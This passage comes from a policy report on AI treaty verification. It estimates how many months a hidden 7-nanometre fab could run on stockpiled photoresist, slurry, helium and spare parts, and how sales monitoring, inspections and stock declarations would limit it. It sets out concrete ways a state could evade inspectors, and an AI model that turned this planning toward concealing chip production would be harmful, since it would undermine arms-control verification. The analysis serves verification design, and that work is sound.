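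The model reproduces these patterns, but Kim partly fitted it to them. Nobody can observe how likely Korean companies thought a ban was, so Kim estimated it from the number of news articles about the dispute and adjusted the estimate to match six observed changes in imports. Two other results are more persuasive. The model still produces the patterns when Kim assumes that all three chemicals are equally easy to replace and face the same extra costs. It also predicts how companies would have reacted if Japan had extended the controls to other inputs, and some of those predictions match what Korean companies did with inputs that Japan had not named. The companies may have been stocking up in case Japan added to its list.

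A state equipping a hidden fab would face the same choice for each input. It would gain most from storing materials, such as ArF resist, that come from one or two foreign suppliers, and could spend less effort on those that its own chemical industry makes. Unlike a commercial company, which can wait for a warning before it starts to buy, the state would have to finish buying before the agreement took effect.

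### Neon and helium in 2022

The 2022 shortages provide less evidence about how long stocks last. Ukraine had been a large producer of the purified neon that DUV lasers need, and the war interrupted that supply. Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock* says the shortage pushed South Korea to look for other suppliers and to start producing neon and helium at home. The reference fab needs very little neon, so storing it would be easier than finding new suppliers or producing it.

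Helium was short that year for several reasons. Physics Today's *helium is again in short supply* lists maintenance at two of Qatar's three helium plants and the closure of an Algerian plant, whose gas went to Europe by pipeline instead. Four of the five major suppliers rationed their customers to roughly half the normal amount.

Buyers do not seem to have become less dependent on Qatar afterwards. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan's chipmakers took nearly 88% of their rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. Rare gases include more than helium, so the figure is an imperfect guide to helium dependence, but it suggests that commercial buyers soon stop paying for security of supply once a shortage ends.

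### Helium in 2026

Iranian drone attacks stopped helium production at Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas complex, on 2 March 2026. A second round of strikes later that month caused damage that QatarEnergy expected to take years to repair (Chan 2026, *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*). The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also trapped about 200 of the insulated containers that carry liquid helium. These cost about $1 million each, so there were few spares elsewhere that suppliers could fill in the United States.

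People then estimated how much helium the chipmakers had, and their answers ranged from about six weeks to about six months. The six-week figure came from a consultant who spoke to the New York Times, according to Tom's Hardware. TrendForce, citing Taiwanese and Korean newspapers, reported more than two months at TSMC and about six months at Samsung and SK hynix. The Taiwanese memory maker Winbond said it usually kept three to six months' worth of critical gases and materials. *Helium Crisis Fear?*, a Reuters report in the Deccan Herald, quoted an unnamed employee of a Samsung supplier who put the two Korean companies' stocks at four to six months.

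Some of the disagreement is probably about what counts as stock. A fab may have a few weeks of helium on site and a claim on much more in a supplier's tanks or caverns. Containers already at sea also count for some purposes. Helium consultant Phil Kornbluth told Chan that nobody had run out yet because shipments from before the attack were still arriving in Asia. An undeclared fab could use only what was in its own stores or in stores its government controlled.

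Chipmakers responded by buying elsewhere. Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, reports that the United States became their leading source of helium and other noble gases. According to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*, American helium exports have risen 70% since the war began. A Korean official told Reuters that companies were paying a premium and that securing stock mattered more than price.

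Other users absorbed much of the shortage. Axios' *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies* (2026) reported in April that distributors were offering some customers half their normal supply. CBS News describes one such customer, a University of Chicago laboratory that had to choose which of its machines to give up. Chipmakers were among the first to be supplied. Petroni and Orru's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* quotes an analyst at the credit rating agency Moody's, who says that chip companies can outbid nearly every other buyer and that helium caverns hold more than the chip industry uses in a year.

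### Did chip output fall?

The clearest early sign of trouble came from VAT, a Swiss maker of components for chipmaking machines. In March a VAT executive said the helium shortage was already affecting production at his company and others, according to Newsmax's *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026). He gave no figures and was not speaking for a fab.

Hutcheson found no measurable effect on chip sales or production after ten weeks. GlobalFoundries expected the extra cost to take about half a percentage point off its profit margin each quarter. By late June, Infineon and STMicroelectronics, two European chipmakers, had also told investors or reporters that their production was unaffected.

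The helium shortage continued into the autumn. Spot prices had tripled since the start of the war, according to a former Air Liquide executive quoted by CBS News. One of the three helium suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, was rationing it. In Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026), Kornbluth said the shortage would probably end at once if the Strait of Hormuz opened, but in October that did not look likely.

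On 6 November, eight months after production stopped, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) quoted a chemistry professor who had not heard of any company shutting a plant. This is weak evidence, since she does not run a fab and a company could cut output quietly. TSMC's sales also suggest that its fabs kept running. KJZZ's *Arizona chipmakers show strong earnings despite volatile year for tech stocks* (2026) reports that TSMC's latest quarterly revenue was about 50% higher than a year earlier. Revenue also depends on prices and on which chips a company sells, but growth that large would be unlikely if TSMC had seriously cut its wafer output.

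### How long the helium stocks would have lasted

Qatar supplied only part of each country's helium, which makes the episode a weaker test than it appears. A fab that holds *S* months' worth of helium and loses a fraction *f* of its deliveries draws *f* months' worth from stock each month, so its stock lasts *S* / *f* months. A fab that loses all its deliveries has *f* = 1 and can run for only *S* months.

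The table applies this to the stocks reported in March. It assumes that each company depends on Qatar as much as its country does, finds no replacement, and uses helium at its normal rate. South Korea took 64.7% of its helium from Qatar in 2025. TrendForce gives about 30% for Taiwan, far below Hsiao's 88% for rare gases, so the table includes both figures.

| Reported stock | Share of supply lost | Stock lasts with Qatar's share lost | Stock lasts with all supply lost |
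|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks, chipmakers in general | 64.7% | 2.1 months | 1.4 months |
| Four months, Samsung and SK hynix | 64.7% | 6.2 months | 4 months |
| Six months, Samsung and SK hynix | 64.7% | 9.3 months | 6 months |
| Two months, TSMC | 30% | 6.7 months | 2 months |
| Two months, TSMC | 88% | 2.3 months | 2 months |

Even a Korean fab with six weeks of helium would have reached Hutcheson's ten weeks (2.3 months) with almost no gap in supply, especially as containers kept arriving for the first few weeks. We therefore cannot tell from his finding whether the true stock was six weeks or six months.

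By 6 November, only a Korean company with six months' stock of helium could still have been running without new supplies. The other fabs must have found replacement supplies or had more helium than anyone reported. Replacement is more likely, given the reports of purchases from the United States. Nobody has yet seen how long a large fab can run on stored helium alone.

### Resist solvents and the year it takes to requalify

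The same war also threatened the supply of photoresist, which is mostly solvent, usually PGME or PGMEA. Chemical companies make both solvents from propylene oxide, which they make from propylene, which comes from naphtha, a light oil from refineries. TrendForce's *Japan Photoresist Suppliers Flag Shortage* (2026) reports that Japan gets more than 40% of its naphtha from the Middle East. In April, Japanese resist makers had warned or were preparing to warn customers such as Samsung and SK hynix of trouble obtaining raw materials. Undercoats and thinners use the same solvents, so a shortage would affect several lithography materials at once.

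TrendForce cites an estimate that existing stocks and partial substitution from the United States could support chip output for about six months. The same report puts chipmakers' buffers of key materials at several weeks to a few months, so the estimate does not mean that they hold six months of resist. New American supplies would have to cover the rest of the six months.

Japanese resist makers could buy their solvents from South Korea or China instead, but the change would require requalification. This typically takes about a year for Samsung and SK hynix, and longer for the most advanced processes. Approving a new source of gas is quicker but still takes months, according to The Korea Herald's *Iran tensions rattle chip supply chains, raise gas risks*.

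A commercial stock of one to six months does not cover the year it takes to requalify with a different resist. A fab with two months of resist that started requalification the day deliveries stopped would be idle for about ten months. Commercial fabs accept this risk because they expect to keep getting the original material from some source.

An undeclared fab could probably qualify a change of material in less than a year, because part of that time goes to satisfying customers that their chips have not changed, and an undeclared fab's only customer is its owner. Assuming a wafer needs one to one and a half days for each mask layer, it takes 80 to 120 days to pass through the reference fab, so two consecutive trials would take five to eight months. Engineers can test a single layer much faster, but only finished chips show how the change affects yield.

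A state can avoid most of this delay by qualifying two or three resists while it can still buy them all. If one aged badly, the fab could switch to another, though it would need test wafers and a larger cold store.

### How far to trust the reported stocks

Almost every inventory figure from 2026 came from someone with an interest in it. SK hynix, which had shareholders and customers to reassure, said there was "almost no chance" that the shortage would affect it. Korean ministers wanted to calm the public. Samsung and SK hynix declined to discuss inventory with reporters in March, so the four-to-six-month figure rests on an anonymous supplier and press reports.

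Some of the alarm was also self-interested. Cliff Cain, who described the rationing to Axios, runs a helium exploration company that would benefit from high prices. The consultants' motives are less obvious, but they sell advice about shortages. The middle of the range, two to four months of helium at a large Asian chipmaker, seems a fair guess, though it could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

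Reported stocks also vary by material, so helium may not be the first input to run out. The Korea Herald says Korean stocks of bromine, which goes into etching gases, typically cover up to six months, and that bromine's toxicity limits how much companies keep. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up CO₂ buying as supplies tighten* (Wang, 2026) reports that South Korea's stocks of high-purity carbon dioxide fell below their normal buffer in June. Carbon dioxide rarely appears in discussions of chip supply, so a planner could easily have left it out of a stockpile.

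If the stocks of 2019 are typical, a fab with ordinary inventories and no deliveries would probably stop within one to three months. That is this report's own estimate, based on the one to two months that Shilov gives for the controlled chemicals plus some extra time for stretching what is left. An unprepared fab might keep its machines running for six to 18 months, so a lack of materials would stop it first.

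### What a state that plans ahead could do

Commercial inventories are small mostly because companies expect the next delivery to arrive. Storing more would tie up money and space, and some of the stock would expire unused. Physical limits would allow much larger stockpiles, as the long shelf lives of sealed gases and blank wafers suggest.

Cost would not stop a determined state from building a stockpile. Japanese resist imported into South Korea in 2018 averaged about $150 a kilogram, according to Makioka and Zhang's data, so the reference fab's two-year supply of 19 tonnes would cost about $2.9 million. The resists for the finest layers cost more, but even at ten times that price, the supply would cost less than 0.3% as much as a $10 billion fab. Two years of helium would cost about $1 million at the pre-war price of $500 per thousand cubic feet, or about $4 million at the $2,000 that analysts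 feared.

Governments can also build up stocks for a whole industry. DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026) reports one such effort in June. China uses about 24 million cubic metres of helium a year, based on an estimate that 1.2 million covers 5% of demand. A one-month reserve would hold 2 million cubic metres, enough to supply the reference fab for more than 60 years. A reserve built for hospitals and declared fabs could therefore supply one small hidden fab, and the loss would be hard to notice.

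Resist and slurry are harder to stockpile because they age in storage, however large the stock. Samsung's purchase of six to ten months' worth of resist shows that a leading chipmaker was willing to rely on that much, but the supply cuts provide no public example of a fab running on resist stored for two years. The central estimate of 24 months for ArF resist therefore depends on laboratory tests and chemistry. A state with its own fabs could check the estimate before an agreement took effect by setting aside a few hundred bottles and making chips with them two years later.

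## How many months a hidden fab could run

With three years of supplies in store and no new deliveries, the reference fab would probably run for about 16 months, until its polishing slurry scratched too many wafers. A state that made its own slurry and ordinary chemicals could keep the fab running for about 22 months. If it could also swap ageing materials for fresh ones at its declared fabs, the fab would run for about 27 months, until spare parts ran out. These figures are calculated from the estimates for each material and for spare parts, and several of those estimates are guesses. No published study seems to have made this calculation.

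### The calculation

An input's endurance is the time until it runs out or spoils, whichever comes first. Without spoilage, it would last *S* / (*c* × *w*) months, where *S* is the stock on the day deliveries stop, *c* is the amount each wafer uses, and *w* is the number of wafers started per month. It spoils after *R* months, where *R* is its usable life minus the age of the newest stock on the day deliveries stop.

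Photoresist shows how the two limits interact. At 0.16 litres per wafer and 5,000 wafer starts, the reference fab uses 800 litres a month, so a 36-month stock is 28,800 litres. If the resist stays usable for 24 months and the newest bottles are two months old, *R* is 22. The fab uses 17,600 litres in those 22 months, and the remaining 11,200 litres expire.

Some stocks shrink steadily instead of expiring on a date. If a share λ of whatever remains disappears each month, the stock falls by λ*S* + *c* × *w* a month, and it reaches zero after

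(1/λ) × ln(1 + λ*S* / (*c* × *w*)) months.

A 12-month supply that loses 2% a month lasts ln(1.24) / 0.02, or about 10.8 months. To run the fab for 12 months, the state would have to start with about 13.6 months' supply.

When a material is lost at a steady rate, a larger stockpile always lasts longer, but each addition extends it by less. If 2% is lost each month, a 60-month supply lasts 39 months. Diborane gas slowly decomposes in its cylinder, but it lasts longer when kept cold. A 36-month supply lasts about 35 months at 4 °C and about 28 months at 20 °C. These figures don't account for the solids that clog the valves.

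The fab's endurance is the smallest value over all its indispensable inputs.

### Months by input

The table below applies this to the reference fab. The central column assumes that the state stored 36 months' supply of every material. That supply lasts 24 months in the low column, where the fab uses 50% more than planned, and 48 months in the high column, where it uses 25% less. The newest stock is two months old in all three columns. The usable lives come from the estimates for each material, and the spare parts figures assume a fab with three years of spares, two extra immersion scanners and a trained repair crew.

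| Input | Endurance, low / central / high | What ends the central case |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made polishing slurry | 10 / 16 / 28 months | Clumps that scratch |
| ArF and KrF photoresist, undercoats | 10 / 22 / 34 months | Spoilage |
| Hydrogen peroxide, ammonia solution | 10 / 22 / 34 months | Decomposition, contamination |
| Fluorine mixtures for lasers | 10 / 22 / 34 months | Reaction with the cylinder |
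| Spare parts and servicing | 12 / 27 / 48 months | Breakdowns |
| i-line photoresist | 10 / 34 / 46 months | Spoilage |
| Germane, disilane, hexafluorobutadiene, delicate metal compounds | 10 / 34 / 46 months | Spoilage |
| Polishing pads, sulphuric and hydrofluoric acid, isopropanol | 10 / 34 / 48 months | Spoilage |
| Diborane, refrigerated | 10 / 35 / 45 months | Amount stored, less decay |
| Blank wafers | 16 / 36 / 48 months | Amount stored |
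| Other process gases, developer, thinners | 22 / 36 / 48 months | Amount stored |
| Neon, argon, krypton, xenon, compressed helium | 24 / 36 / 48 months | Amount stored |
| Nitrogen, oxygen, hydrogen, ultrapure water | No limit while the plant runs | Breakdown of the plant |

Slurry is the limiting input in the central and high columns. In the low column it ties with most of the other perishable materials, because most of the low figures are based on the assumption that a material fails when its stated shelf life ends.

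A fab that bought three years of slurry, about 2,200 totes, could use only 16 months' worth and would waste more than half. A planner who trusted these figures would buy 16 to 18 months of slurry and spend the savings on learning to make it from stored powder.

The fab stops when the first material fails, so if it depends on many materials with uncertain lifetimes, it will probably stop sooner than the shortest central estimate. For example, suppose the ArF resist, the KrF resist and the undercoats each have an even chance of lasting at least 22 months. If those chances were independent, all three would last that long only one time in eight. If each material also had a 90% chance of lasting at least 10 months and a 10% chance of lasting at least 34, the median time to the first failure would be about 14 months.

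The three materials do not really age independently, since they share a cold store and much of their chemistry. Engineers could also test them every month and use the fastest-ageing one first, on layers that tolerate it. Still, the central figures are probably a few months too high.

### Three cases

In the first case, the state has stored every input and makes nothing except water and the gases that any fab makes on site.

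In the second case, the fab makes its own slurry and pads as well as gases, wafers and bulk chemicals, but it still depends on stored resist, undercoats and parts from the machine makers. If it could not make slurry, the time it could run would fall back to 16 months.

The third case assumes that the hidden fab exchanges stored materials, but not spare parts, with declared fabs, so none of the materials expire. The exchange doesn't increase the total amount stored, so the fab still runs out of materials after 36 months in the central estimate.

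| Case | Endurance, low / central / high | Limiting input in the central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. All inputs stored | 10 / 16 / 28 months | Polishing slurry |
| 2. State makes gases, wafers, bulk chemicals and slurry | 10 / 22 / 34 months | ArF and KrF resist, undercoats |
| 3. Stock exchange with declared fabs | 12 / 27 / 48 months | Spare parts and servicing |

The central estimates differ less than the cases might suggest. Making a whole group of materials at home adds only six months, and removing shelf-life limits adds only five more, because another input always runs out soon after. To keep the fab running for more than about 27 months, the state would also need better access to parts.

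### How much China makes itself

China has the strongest incentive to replace foreign chip materials, and its progress shows which case is realistic. China makes most kinds of material to some degree, but hardly any of the resist the reference fab needs for its finest layers.

The broker Founder Securities, citing China's electronic materials association, puts the domestic share at 20–25% for i-line resist and the even older g-line type, about 3% for KrF and under 1% for ArF (summarised in 金融界's *方正证券：光刻材料全链条国产提速 高端品进入规模化交付新阶段*, 2026). The broker also says that a 7-nanometre process can use more than 35 layers of ArF immersion lithography, which fits the assumption that about half of the reference fab's 80 mask layers need it.

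Other sources give higher figures for the older resists. 虎嗅网's *日本，不敢断供光刻胶* (2026), a commentary arguing that Japan would not dare to cut off supplies, says China supplied more than 15% of its own KrF resist in 2025 and more than 30% of its g-line and i-line resist. High figures help its argument, so the association's 3% for KrF seems safer. In late 2025, TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* reported that China met about 5% of its KrF demand and had a national target of 40% self-sufficiency in resist by 2026. The KrF and ArF figures are all well below that target.

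The Chinese supplier Nata earned just over 10 million yuan ($1.44 million) from ArF resist in 2024, according to ECNS's *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency* (2026). A draft listing document on HKEXnews, the Hong Kong stock exchange's filing site, puts China's ArF resist market that year at 2.6 billion yuan. Nata's share was therefore about 0.4%, which is consistent with the figure of less than 1% for all domestic suppliers.

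If half of its layers use ArF immersion resist, the reference fab needs only about five tonnes a year. Nata says it can make 50 tonnes of ArF resist a year, according to TrendForce. Its 2024 sales were much smaller, perhaps one to ten tonnes if the price was between $150 and $1,500 a kilogram. Nata could probably supply enough, but nothing published shows that its resist can print the finest layers of a 7-nanometre chip.

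Customers usually take two to three years to validate a new resist, according to an analyst at the Shanghai broker Sinolink Securities quoted in Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc chỉ tự sản xuất được 3% vật liệu quang khắc*. A hidden fab could move faster, but if it started when deliveries stopped and took the usual time, its stored resist would spoil at 22 months, before validation was finished. ArF resists from Chinese suppliers have already reached a critical stage of validation at leading fabs, according to 中财网's *光刻胶国产替代加速 ArF验证突破引爆供应链重构* (2026), a short market report that may overstate progress to interest investors.

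A Chinese resist could also depend on foreign ingredients. Founder Securities says China still imports most of the resins, light-sensitive compounds and solvents in lithography materials. A state that can mix resist but has to import the resin would need to store the resin as dry powder.

The undercoats would be hard to replace too. Japan's Nissan Chemical has almost half the world market for antireflective coatings and has supplied Chinese fabs from Japan and South Korea. It plans to make them at a new plant in Jiangsu from about 2030, according to 聯合新聞網's *規避地緣政治風險！日產化學擬在陸設半導體材料「地產地銷」體系*. Coatings from Jiangsu would also need requalification before a fab could use them.

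For other materials, the evidence supports the second case. This includes hydrofluoric acid, which had seemed the least certain of the bulk liquids. 世界新聞網's *化學鑰匙石英 中國拚半導體材料國產替代* reports that the Chinese producer Do-Fluoride says it supplies its top-grade acid to Samsung, Hua Hong, CXMT and TSMC's plant in Nanjing. Do-Fluoride can make 40,000 tonnes of electronic-grade acid a year. The reference fab uses about 6,300 tonnes of acids, peroxide and ammonia combined, so even if all of that were hydrofluoric acid, the fab would need less than a sixth of what this one company can make.

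Chinese suppliers have made similar progress in polishing. According to the draft on HKEXnews, two of them held 22.5% and 16.8% of China's market for polishing materials in 2025, and Chinese companies sold about 41% of the pads. One of the two suppliers is the company seeking the listing, and it commissioned these figures, but those for its main rivals come from the annual reports of listed companies. The figures show that China can make slurry in quantity, but they cover sales for every kind of chip, including old and simple ones, so they don't show whether a 7-nanometre fab could use it for all 41 polishing passes.

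Li (2026), in *China's up to 99.2% anti-dumping duty on Japan DCS*, expects that China's provisional duties on Japanese dichlorosilane, a deposition gas, will also move Chinese fabs towards domestic suppliers. It is harder to establish from public figures whether China makes enough silicon wafers and specialty gases of the right grade for a 7-nanometre process, so the second case assumes that it does.

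### Parts and machines from Chinese makers

Chinese-made equipment could eventually make spare parts less of a limit. It made up about 35% of the machines installed at fabs in China in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier, according to Wang (2026), *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. The etching company AMEC said in 2025 that its products covered 30% of the categories of chipmaking equipment. It hopes that, together with partners, it will cover 60% of the high-end categories within five to ten years.

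Lithography is behind, though *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China has begun producing its own immersion machines and is moving towards limited commercial use. *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that the Shanghai company SMEE claims to source more than 90% of the key components in its wafer lithography machines within China. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure how well the machines print.

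Local components would help the reference fab less than the percentage suggests, because its scanners came from ASML and a stage designed for an SMEE machine will not fit them. To use one, the fab would have to replace whole scanners and then requalify every layer they print. But few parts may be critical. Patel and colleagues count fewer than 100 critical components from specific suppliers worth restricting, including precision mask stages and the radio-frequency generators that power plasma. A state could concentrate on storing or copying those.

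If China mastered ArF resist and undercoats but not the critical parts, a hidden fab in the second case could run for 27 months instead of 22. If China mastered the parts too, a hidden fab could run indefinitely.

### What changes the answer

The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the central estimate in months. Case numbers are those of the table above.

| Change | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
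|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 22 | 27 |
| Fab four times as large, with four times the stock, machines and spares | 16 | 22 | 27 |
| Fab runs at half speed | 16 | 22 | 36 |
| Newest stock six months old at the start | 12 | 18 | 27 |
| Operator discards materials at their stated shelf life | 10 | 10 | 27 |
| Only 24 months of materials stored | 16 | 22 | 24 |
| Fab makes slurry from stored powder | 22 | 22 | 27 |
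| Resists and undercoats usable for 36 months | 16 | 27 | 27 |
| Engineers cannot keep scanners aligned beyond 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Fab size barely affects how many months a fab could run, because slurry and resist spoil at the same rate regardless of quantity. A smaller fab needs a smaller stockpile but produces fewer wafers. With 1,000 wafer starts a month, it would also run for about 16 months in the first case, but it would finish only 16,000 wafers, compared with 80,000 for the larger fab. Its need for spare parts is harder to predict. It would need only one immersion scanner, and a failure would stop production unless the fab kept a spare scanner.

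Running the fab more slowly helps only in the third case. If half of all breakdowns come from use and half from age, running at half speed cuts the failure rate by a quarter, and the parts last 36 months instead of 27. But the fab would then start 90,000 wafers in total instead of 135,000, so a state that wants as many chips as possible would not slow down. It might do so if it expected to buy parts again later.

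In the first case the operator has a reason to speed up, because the slurry will spoil after 16 months and any wafers not started by then are lost. Three immersion scanners could handle 6,000 wafer starts a month if all of them worked. At that speed the fab would start 96,000 wafers in 16 months, and its 36-month stock would still last 30 months. But any scanner failure would cut output at once.

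A state could buy its slurry gradually over the year before the cut-off without shortening the fab's run, as long as the last shipment was fresh. The oldest totes would already be 12 months old at the cut-off, but the fab could use those first and open the newest ones last. Only the age of the newest tote would then limit how long the fab could run. If the state had to stop buying early, for example because a supplier grew suspicious, the fab would lose one month of running for every month without a delivery before the cut-off.

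The most serious risk, shown in the last row of the table, is that the fab's engineers might not be able to keep the scanners aligned without the maker's help. If so, careful storage would gain the state very little, and the fab would stop running after about a year in all three cases. Nobody has tested this publicly, because ASML's engineers have stayed in Chinese fabs.

The table also does not account for planners forgetting to stockpile an input. If they missed one chemical that the state could not buy at home, production would stop when the ordinary stock ran out, perhaps within three months. A fab that had already been running for a year would have purchase records for every material, so this risk applies mainly to new plants.

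### From months to chips

Each wafer is cut into dies, the pieces of silicon that become chips. Assume that a wafer holds 60 large dies and that 40% of them work. About 60 dies fit on a wafer when each measures some 850 square millimetres, close to the most a scanner can print in one exposure. Under these assumptions, the reference fab's 60,000 wafers a year would give 60,000 × 60 × 0.4 = 1.44 million working dies.

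Huawei's Ascend 910C joins two dies in one processor, so the same output would make 720,000 910Cs. The earlier CSIS estimate of eight 910Cs per wafer gives only 480,000 a year. The estimate assumes a yield of just 20% but implies about 80 smaller dies on each wafer.

| Case | Months | Wafers | Working dies | Two-die processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. All inputs stored | 16 | 80,000 | 1.9 million | 960,000 |
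| 2. State makes most materials | 22 | 110,000 | 2.6 million | 1.3 million |
| 3. Stock exchange | 27 | 135,000 | 3.2 million | 1.6 million |

In the first case, the low and high endurance estimates give 1.2 million and 3.4 million dies. If yield were 20% instead of 40%, every die and processor count in the table would halve, the same loss as stopping the fab halfway through.

These totals are for a fab whose production line is already full when deliveries stop. Wafers take roughly three to four months to pass through the line, so a fab that started with an empty one would finish about 15,000 to 20,000 fewer. The fab also must finish its last wafers before the limiting input fails, because any wafer that still needs polishing when the slurry goes bad has to be scrapped.

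Ageing materials would reduce the totals only slightly. If yield stayed at 40% for a year, then fell steadily to 20% by the end of the run, the fab would make 1.8 million dies instead of 1.9 million in the first case, and 2.3 million instead of 2.6 million in the second. Running for six more months on even older material, at a 10% yield, would add only 180,000 dies, less than two months of normal production, and would wear out machines that the state could not easily repair.

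The first case would give the state 960,000 processors. That is almost a year of Huawei's output under McGuire's median assumption, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, that the company will make one million AI chips in 2026. He cites DeepSeek's researchers, who found that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an Nvidia H100, so the 960,000 processors would match about 580,000 H100s. McGuire estimates that the largest data centre of late 2025 had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, which have similar processing power to H100s but faster memory.

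### Memory and packaging

The high-bandwidth memory that each AI chip needs may run short before any material in the fab does. McGuire reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished AI chips, because the United States restricted exports of this memory in December 2024. Each chip uses two dies, so 1.5 million dies would have been enough for 750,000 chips, and the memory shortage limited output to 27–40% of that. At the same ratio, the first case would give 260,000 to 380,000 finished processors instead of 960,000.

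The same formula applies to memory. If each processor needs eight memory stacks (an assumption), the reference fab's 12 processors per wafer need 96 stacks, or 480,000 a month. Finished memory should keep for years in sealed, dry packs, so only the amount bought would limit how long the supply lasts. A state with three million stacks could finish processors for about six months. It would need 7.7 million stacks to match 16 months of wafers.

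The plant that packages the dies with the memory has its own perishable inputs. The draft on HKEXnews lists photoresists, adhesives for temporary bonding and the resin that fills the gap beneath a mounted chip. Packaging needs less precise machines than the fab does, and working dies keep well. The state could therefore store dies from a 16-month run and package them into AI chips years later, once it had obtained enough memory.

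## What the estimate means for inspectors

A hidden fab with three years of supplies would probably run for about 16 months before it had to buy anything, or about 27 months if it swapped ageing stock with declared fabs. Inspectors who monitored only sales would notice nothing in that time. They could do better by checking what a state bought before the agreement and by counting its chipmaking machines as soon as the agreement starts.

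### What the treaty proposals rely on

Most of the checks Baker suggests for fabs apply to declared ones. At these, inspectors could meter the machines, search the building for secret rooms and watch the gates for undeclared shipments. For undeclared fabs, he relies on intelligence, sales monitoring and short-notice inspections.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue for tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Three, among them Scher and Thiergart's, include fab inspections, and two include export controls on fab equipment.

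The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would halt AI chip production at any fab that inspectors could not monitor. Parties could transfer AI chipmaking equipment to each other only with the consent of the whole Executive Council, which would start with the United States and China as members. The council could also cap yearly chip output.

The draft has two gaps that would help the reference fab. Its notes suggest starting with EUV lithography machines as a key input to monitor, but the reference fab has none. The draft also lets parties trade equipment for advanced chips other than AI chips, and a DUV scanner can print either kind. Unless an annex closed that gap, a state could acquire DUV machines even after it joined. The notes also suggest monitoring high-bandwidth memory, which would hinder a hidden programme more than monitoring EUV machines, because the state would have to stockpile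 millions of memory stacks as well.

### What sales monitoring misses

When a state buys its stock before the agreement, the evidence is in old invoices, customs data and bank transfers. These show that somebody bought photoresist, but not where it is now. If the state's own companies made the material, the state also controls the records.

Koopmanschap and Barten reason that once an agreement controls all new chips, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins. A hidden fab with stockpiled materials would break that assumption, because it would keep making unrecorded chips for one or two years.

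Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Under the older safeguards agreements, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not monitor uranium at mines and mills, so, as Baker notes, it couldn't total a state's uranium production and check that none was missing. He found four states in which the agency investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of them mainly from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War. Inspectors looking for hidden fabs might depend just as heavily on tips from intelligence agencies.

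### A 9-month stockpile and a 30-month one

Suppose the reference fab starts running on its stockpile the day the agreement takes effect and finishes 5,000 wafers a month. When the stockpile runs out, the fab has to order more materials, and the inspectors monitoring sales catch it at once. Each extra month of stock therefore lets the fab finish another 5,000 wafers before inspectors catch it.

Suppose inspectors also search suspected sites once a year, at months 12 and 24, and each round has a 30% chance of finding the fab. They might also check past purchases. The state hands over its declarations after 120 days, and inspectors spend two more months comparing them with suppliers' records, which has a 50% chance of leading them to the fab at month 6. These probabilities are all invented. The table gives the average number of wafers the fab would finish before it stopped.

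| Checks in place | 9 months' endurance | 30 months' endurance |
|---|---|---|
| Sales monitoring only | 45,000 | 150,000 |
| Sales monitoring, yearly inspections | 45,000 | 117,000 |
| Sales monitoring, inspections every six months | 40,500 | 83,000 |
| Sales monitoring, check of past purchases | 37,500 | 90,000 |
| Sales monitoring, check of past purchases, yearly inspections | 37,500 | 73,000 |

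Yearly inspections would not reduce the output of a fab whose stockpile lasts nine months, because the fab would stop running before the first round began. Inspectors might still find the idle building, but the chips would be elsewhere. If the stockpile lasted 16 months, the central estimate, only one yearly round would fall within the run, and average output would drop from 80,000 wafers to 74,000.

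Random timing would help at no extra cost, and Baker recommends it. If the yearly visit could come on any day, it would fall within a nine-month run three times out of four. The average output would then be about 40,000 wafers, slightly less than with two visits a year on fixed dates.

Checking past purchases is more valuable than yearly inspections in both columns because it happens early. The example probably overstates its value in the nine-month case, since a smaller stock is harder to spot in purchase records. None of the checks prevents a serious violation, because even 37,500 wafers would yield about 450,000 two-die processors if the state had enough memory for them.

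### Declaring stocks and machines

Inspectors could close part of the gap in four ways.

| Response | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stock declarations at entry | Companies reveal their inventories | A cheating state leaves out the hidden store |
| Reconstruction of earlier purchases | Suppliers open several years of sales records | A small fab's purchases look like ordinary variation |
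| Audits of declared fabs' use | Lost production, risk to secret recipes | Swapped stock leaves the totals unchanged |
| Priority for short-lived inputs | Low, because there are few suppliers | Reveals nothing until the stock runs out |

The draft by Scher and colleagues includes a model for declarations. Within 120 days, each party would submit a register of its large clusters of AI chips, with their location, type, quantity and serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The same kind of register could cover photoresist, slurry and lithography machines.

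A cheating state would leave its hidden stockpile out of its declaration, but a warehouse of undeclared photoresist would be a violation in itself, so inspectors could act before they found the fab. False statements also give inspectors something to disprove. Baker describes how Syria told the IAEA that some material was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, although the shipping documents listed its use as filtering acid.

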